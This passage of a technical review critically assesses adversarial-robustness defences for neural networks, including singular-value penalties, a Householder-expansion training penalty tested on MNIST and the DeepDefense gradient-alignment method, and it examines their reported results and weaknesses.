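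Reducing singular values may not be enough to make a network robust. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) penalised the sum of each layer's singular values, which makes the layers easier to compress. Accuracy under attack fell sharply as the penalty grew, probably because the penalty removes the small singular values first and the network then has to rely on a few strong directions. Penalising only the largest singular value instead makes the directions more equal in strength.

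Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, found that attacks on models that describe images push the internal features towards the weakest singular directions of the next linear layer, which that layer almost ignores. When they added this effect to an attack's objective, the descriptions of attacked images became less similar to the original descriptions than under the best of six other attacks. The similarity score fell by a further 8% to 20% on Qwen2.5-VL, but by at most 0.8% on Gemma 3. They chose the target layers by testing each one on a validation set, which may explain some of the advantage.

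This is compatible with Roth and colleagues' result because they compared the input perturbation with the directions that the network amplifies most, whereas Ramanaik and colleagues measured where the whole feature vector ends up relative to the next layer's weights. A small input change can move the features a long way and leave them mostly in directions that the next layer suppresses, so that information about the image is lost. A penalty on the largest singular values limits how far the features move but does not prevent them from ending up in those suppressed directions.

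## Training against selected input directions

The data-dependent penalty that Roth and colleagues tested needs several passes through the network to find one sensitive input direction per image. The loss gradient takes less computation, but they argue that it amounts to a single step of power iteration and usually approximates the leading singular vector poorly. In their view, this is why networks trained with one-step attacks or gradient penalties still fail under iterative attacks.

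Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, look for several sensitive directions without computing any input gradients.

### The low-rank Householder expansion

The method relies on an identity that Rim, Suri and colleagues derived in *A Stability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2024) to study a tsunami-forecasting network. Take a network with L layers, weight matrices W_1 to W_L, a ReLU after every layer except the last, and no constants b. W_L is the output weight matrix W.

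Let a be the vector of numbers entering one ReLU, and let |a| be the same vector with every entry made positive. The ReLU's output is the average of the two, (a + |a|)/2. Since a and |a| have the same length, a mirror reflection can turn one into the other. A Householder reflection writes this as |a| = a − 2v(v·a), where v is a unit vector perpendicular to the mirror. Taking the average gives

ReLU(a) = a − v(v·a) = (I − vvᵀ)a

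where I is the identity matrix. The vector v points along the negative part of a. For a = (3, −4, −3), the negative part is (0, −4, −3), which has length 5, so v is (0, 0.8, 0.6) up to its sign. Then v·a = −5, and subtracting −5v from a gives (3, 0, 0), as the ReLU does.

Replacing every ReLU in this way turns the network into a product of matrices:

f(x) = W_L (I − v_{L−1}v_{L−1}ᵀ) W_{L−1} … (I − v_1v_1ᵀ) W_1 x

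Multiplying out the brackets gives 2^(L−1) terms. One of them contains no v and is the fixed matrix F_0 = W_L…W_1. Each of the others contains at least one factor v_lv_lᵀ, so it has rank one and responds to a single input direction. That direction depends only on the lowest layer l that contributes such a factor:

ψ_l = W_1ᵀ W_2ᵀ … W_lᵀ v_l

There are only L − 1 of these directions, so the sum of all the other terms, F_σ, has rank at most L − 1. An eight-layer network has 127 such terms but only seven directions. F_σ depends on the image because every v_l does.

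The formula for the directions ψ_l uses the weights of all the layers below the output, W_1 to W_{L−1}, but not W, which affects only how F_σ changes the logits. The method therefore extends the search for relevant directions beyond the last layer and is not an application of the row space of W. Unlike the vectors Jᵀ(w_c − w_k), the vectors ψ_l are not guaranteed to account for every first-order change in the decision, and one of them could even move the features entirely within the null space of W.

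### What the expansion leaves out

The formula gives the exact output at x. To study nearby inputs, both papers hold the vectors v_l fixed, which gives an approximation whose slope differs from the original network's. Rim and colleagues point out that this approximation doesn't preserve the zeros that a ReLU produces, so it differs from the usual linearisation.

A network with W_1 = I and a single output with weights (1, 1, 1) maps the input (3, −4, −3) to 3. Its true gradient at this input is (1, 0, 0), because small changes to the second and third coordinates leave their ReLUs at zero. The frozen network's gradient is (1, −0.12, 0.16).

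The expansion's one direction here is (0, 0.8, 0.6). Along it, F_σ falls by 1.4 per unit and F_0 rises by 1.4, so the network's output stays at 3 for the first five units. The cancellation won't usually be exact in a trained network, but this simple example shows that a large response in F_σ doesn't imply a large response in the network. Johnson and Rim say that the directions are, by construction, those that the network amplifies most. The algebra doesn't establish this, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

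Some early evidence came from the tsunami network, which predicts wave heights from ground movements recorded at 60 stations. In one example, PGD changed the input by 0.5% and the forecast by 36%. When Rim and colleagues kept only the part of the perturbation inside the span of the estimated directions and rescaled it to the original size, the forecast changed by 34%. The part outside the span, rescaled in the same way, changed the forecast by 8% according to a figure caption and 3% according to the main text.

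### Do adversarial perturbations lie in this subspace?

Johnson and Rim repeated the test on a convolutional network for MNIST with 99.48% clean accuracy. The expansion requires every nonlinear step to be a ReLU, so they rewrote max pooling using max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). This turned three ReLU layers into seven and gave seven directions in a 784-dimensional input space.

When the l2 norm of the perturbations was 0.1 times that of the image, AutoAttack had a success rate of 28.01%. Removing the seven-dimensional subspace from the perturbations reduced this to 9.20%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension reduced it only to 25.42%. The attack's success therefore depends partly on the component of the perturbations that lies in the seven-dimensional subspace.

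A random subspace is a weak control. Johnson and Rim describe the perturbations as smooth, like smudged pencil, whereas random directions look like noise and have little in common with any smooth image. Seven smooth directions that don't come from the expansion would be a better control.

The test also doesn't show that an attacker needs this subspace. Suppose the subspace contains half the squared length of the gradient of the logit gap. Removing the subspace component from the best perturbation halves its first-order effect, but an attacker who searches again outside the subspace can get the original effect with a perturbation only √2 times as long.

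Each direction is a weak attack on its own. Moving an image along one direction at a relative size of 0.1 succeeded on 0.64% of images, while AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01% at the same size. With steps of up to three times that size, the directions' combined success rate reached 7.79%, compared with 1.88% for random vectors.

### The training penalty

The natural way to use these directions would be to shift each training image along them and penalise any change in the prediction. Johnson and Rim start from this idea, but their penalty never perturbs an image. The singular vectors they would need are expensive to compute, so they work with changes to the logits instead:

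1. At each hidden layer l, take the difference between the ReLU's output and its input, ReLU(a_l) − a_l.
2. Pass this vector through the remaining layers with their ReLUs removed. The result, φ_l, has one number per class.
3. Add γφ_l to the image's logits, where γ is a random number between −1 and 1.
4. Penalise the cross-entropy between the resulting probabilities and the original ones.

The penalty is summed over all hidden layers. At each update, the researchers scale it to 1% of the ordinary loss. Training needs only the usual gradients with respect to the weights, not gradients with respect to the input.

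A network could lower this penalty without becoming more robust. In the example above, φ is 7. If the numbers entering the ReLU were (3, −0.04, −0.03) instead of (3, −4, −3), the output would still be 3 and φ would fall to 0.07. But the network would be less stable, because the third unit would switch on after a change of 0.03 instead of 3. In the MNIST experiment, φ shrank by about two orders of magnitude, but that alone doesn't show that the network became more robust, so the evidence has to come from the attack results.

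### Cost and robustness

These are the accuracies under AutoAttack for four networks with the same architecture. The adversarially trained networks used perturbations with a relative size of 0.075, which is an l2 distance of about 0.69 for a typical MNIST image with an l2 norm of 9.2.

| Relative l2 size | Ordinary training | Householder penalty | 3-step adversarial training | 40-step adversarial training |
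|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 99.10% | 99.20% | 99.17% | 99.16% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.050 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.100 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

The penalty matches 40-step adversarial training for perturbations up to a relative size of 0.012, and 3-step training up to 0.020. Johnson and Rim treat this as their main result, but perturbations this small do little harm even to an ordinary network. At 0.020, the ordinary network still classifies 98.63% of images correctly, only 39 fewer per 10,000 than the best defended network.

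The results at larger sizes are more informative about the method. At 0.075, the penalty adds 6.5 points to the ordinary network's accuracy, while 40-step training adds 8.2. This shows that training without input gradients can make a network substantially more robust. The improvement carries over less well to l-infinity perturbations. At a limit of 0.1, the penalised network has 70.05% accuracy, compared with 86.47% for 3-step training.

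An epoch with the penalty took 12.7 seconds, about as long as an epoch of adversarial training with 2.8 PGD steps. An epoch of 40-step training took 110.5 seconds, 8.7 times as long as with the penalty. But 3-step training would take about 13.4 seconds per epoch, 5% more than the penalty, and it produces a more robust network at every tested perturbation size from 0.025 upwards. On this evidence, 3-step adversarial training is the better choice. The penalised network was also chosen by validation accuracy from 25 random initialisations, and the time per epoch doesn't include this selection.

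The evaluation looks sound. The finished network is a standard deterministic network, so AutoAttack can attack it directly. At a perturbation size of 0.075, its accuracy was 98.47% on perturbations transferred from the undefended network, 97.28% on those from a second penalised network, and 94.94% under direct attack. Direct attack should lower accuracy the most if the network's gradients are useful. Using AutoAttack mattered because 20 runs of 1,000-step PGD succeeded on only 9.79% of images for the undefended network at a size of 0.1, about a third of AutoAttack's rate.

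Johnson and Rim acknowledge that they tested only MNIST, focused on small perturbations and provided no certificate. The directions describe the network near the clean image and don't depend on the label, so they may not point towards the nearest decision boundary. At the usual MNIST l-infinity perturbation limit of 0.3, neither their network nor the adversarially trained ones keep useful accuracy.

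### DeepDefense and gradient-feature alignment

*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) aims to control the direction of the loss gradient. If the gradient g at an image x is parallel to x, then g·δ = 0 for every perturbation δ perpendicular to x, so to first order such perturbations can't raise the loss.

The method applies this idea inside the network. At each chosen layer, it takes the features F and the gradient of the loss with respect to F, and adds

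β · (1 − cos(F, gradient))

to the training loss, where β sets the strength. The penalty is zero when the two vectors point the same way. The main version uses the first three layers.

Aligning the loss gradient with the input doesn't make the gradient shorter, so an attacker can still move along the input, where the loss now rises fastest. Lin, Yeap and Kiringa set this aside because they expect such changes mainly to strengthen features that are already present, but this doesn't always hold. Suppose a two-class network has the score s = 21 − 10x₁ and predicts class 1 when s is positive. At the input (2, 0), the score is 1 and the loss for class 1 rises with x₁, so its gradient points exactly along the input. Changing the second coordinate doesn't affect the score, but raising the first by 0.1, or 5%, reaches the decision boundary.

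The constant 21 is what makes this possible. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, prove a related result for ReLU networks without constants. Doubling the input to such a network doubles every logit, so the gap between two logits equals x·q, where q is the gradient of that gap. The first-order distance to the boundary is then

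x·q / ‖q‖ = ‖x‖ · cos(x, q)

In the three-class example, x = (2, 0.5, 1, 0) and q = (1, −2, 0, 0), which gives 1/√5 = 0.447 as before. In these networks, better alignment means a larger distance relative to the length of the image.

This result doesn't justify DeepDefense, because it concerns the gradient of a logit gap and DeepDefense aligns the gradient of the loss. In a network without bias terms, scaling up the pixel values of a correctly classified image widens every gap between the true class's logit and those of the other classes. This lowers the cross-entropy, so its gradient has a negative cosine with the image, whereas DeepDefense trains toward a cosine of +1. Lin, Yeap and Kiringa train with squared error, which allows either sign, and outputs that overshoot their targets can make the cosine positive without moving any decision boundary.

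Alignment also depends on how the pixels are encoded, as Etmann and colleagues note. DeepDefense scales pixels to between −1 and 1, so moving an image in the direction of its own pixel vector raises the contrast around mid-grey. With a scale from 0 to 1, this would brighten the image instead. Changing the scale and adjusting the first layer to match changes the alignment without changing the classifier or its boundaries.

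Etmann and colleagues found that more robust ImageNet networks had higher median alignment, but they trained the networks by penalising the length of the loss gradient, and alignment rose as a result. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) provides better evidence that alignment can improve robustness. It reports that networks trained to have gradients that look meaningful to people, without using perturbed images, had robustness comparable to that of adversarially trained networks. Some forms of alignment may therefore help, but the argument for DeepDefense doesn't show that its form does.

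### DeepDefense on CIFAR-10

In the layers it trained, DeepDefense reached an average cosine between the gradient and the features of about 0.94 on training images but only 0.54 on test images. At 0.54, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the features has 84% of the full length. To first order, an attacker limited to perpendicular changes in those features would need changes only 1.2 times as large as an unrestricted attacker would for the same effect. Lin, Yeap and Kiringa attribute the gap between training and test images to noise in the data and to the network's failure to learn features that help classify the test images. They suggest that data augmentation may reduce it.

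The table shows accuracy under attack, averaged over five training runs. APGD is the self-tuning version of PGD that AutoAttack uses.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 27.42% | 53.17% | 77.86% |
| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 74.57% |
| APGD | 0.12% | 42.52% | 57.82% |
| Square Attack | 8.13% | 27.90% | 57.25% |
| APGD, targeted | 0.00% | 28.04% | 19.35% |
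| AutoAttack | 86.34% | 87.53% | 86.54% |

These figures can't be compared with standard robust accuracies, because the researchers attacked only images that all the compared networks classified correctly, and the table omits the perturbation limits. The AutoAttack row also can't be right if all the attacks used the same limit. AutoAttack includes the targeted APGD attack, which reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero, yet the table reports 86.34% for that network under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack run may have used a much smaller limit.

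The paper highlights DeepDefense's large gains over adversarial training under the fast gradient sign method and APGD, but DeepDefense scores almost nine points lower than adversarial training under targeted APGD. Its lowest score against any of the paper's attacks is 19.35%, compared with 21.63% for adversarial training. This difference is well within the spread between DeepDefense's training runs, so there is no sign of an advantage.

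The results also suggest gradient masking. DeepDefense has 74.57% accuracy under PGD but only 57.25% under the gradient-free Square Attack, which should normally be weaker. An attack that follows the loss gradient, such as PGD, moves in the direction the defence has trained that gradient to point, even if a decision boundary is closer in another direction.

Lin, Yeap and Kiringa describe something similar when they explain why DeepFool and related attacks need perturbations 20 to 30 times as large against their network. They write that these attacks search along the input, where most networks are naturally robust. A different attack might therefore still find a small perturbation. A one-pixel attack, which uses no gradients, worked about equally well on every network, and they acknowledge that their method probably gives little protection against such attacks.

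A suitable adaptive attack would target each of the nine wrong classes with a loss based on logit differences. It could also remove the part of each gradient step that is parallel to the input, and start some runs from perturbations that fool an undefended network.

### Restricted training and restricted attackers

Both defences train the network to resist only selected input changes. This is a legitimate way to save computation, but it only controls the worst loss within the selected set. The worst loss within the attacker's full limit can be much higher. Training on the selected directions may still help against others, but only an unrestricted attack can show whether it does. Johnson and Rim ran such a test and found a partial benefit. DeepDefense's theoretical argument instead assumes that attackers stay within the selected set.

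*Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (Lin, Lau and colleagues, 2020) shows how large the difference can be between two kinds of adversarial training. The researchers built a dataset of ImageNet-like pictures that an image generator can produce exactly from short codes. One kind of training perturbed only the code, so every training image still came from the generator. The other perturbed pixels by up to 4/255.

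| Training | Clean | 50-step PGD on pixels | 50-step PGD on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Perturbed codes | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Perturbed pixels | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Training on perturbed codes gave 27.53% accuracy against the same kind of attack and almost 0% against ordinary PGD. It also raised clean accuracy, which fits the conclusion of *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) that robustness to realistic perturbations of this kind is essentially good generalisation. Training on perturbed pixels didn't protect well against changes to the code, because those can alter pixels by more than 4/255. Only training on both kinds of perturbation gave reasonable accuracy against both attacks.

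Testing a model only against a restricted attack can overestimate its robustness. *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco, 2024) limited the matrix rank of the perturbation in each colour channel. With ranks up to 10% of the maximum and the same l2 limit as full PGD, the low-rank attack left one robust CIFAR-10 model with 75.2% accuracy, compared with 69.8% under full PGD, and one robust ImageNet model with 45.5%, compared with 39.9%.

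Savostianova and colleagues also report that the low-rank attack beats full PGD when their perturbations have the same nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). But this allows the low-rank attack a larger l2 norm. For example, a perturbation with ten singular values of 1 has the same nuclear norm as one with a single singular value of 10, but their l2 norms are about 3.2 and 10.
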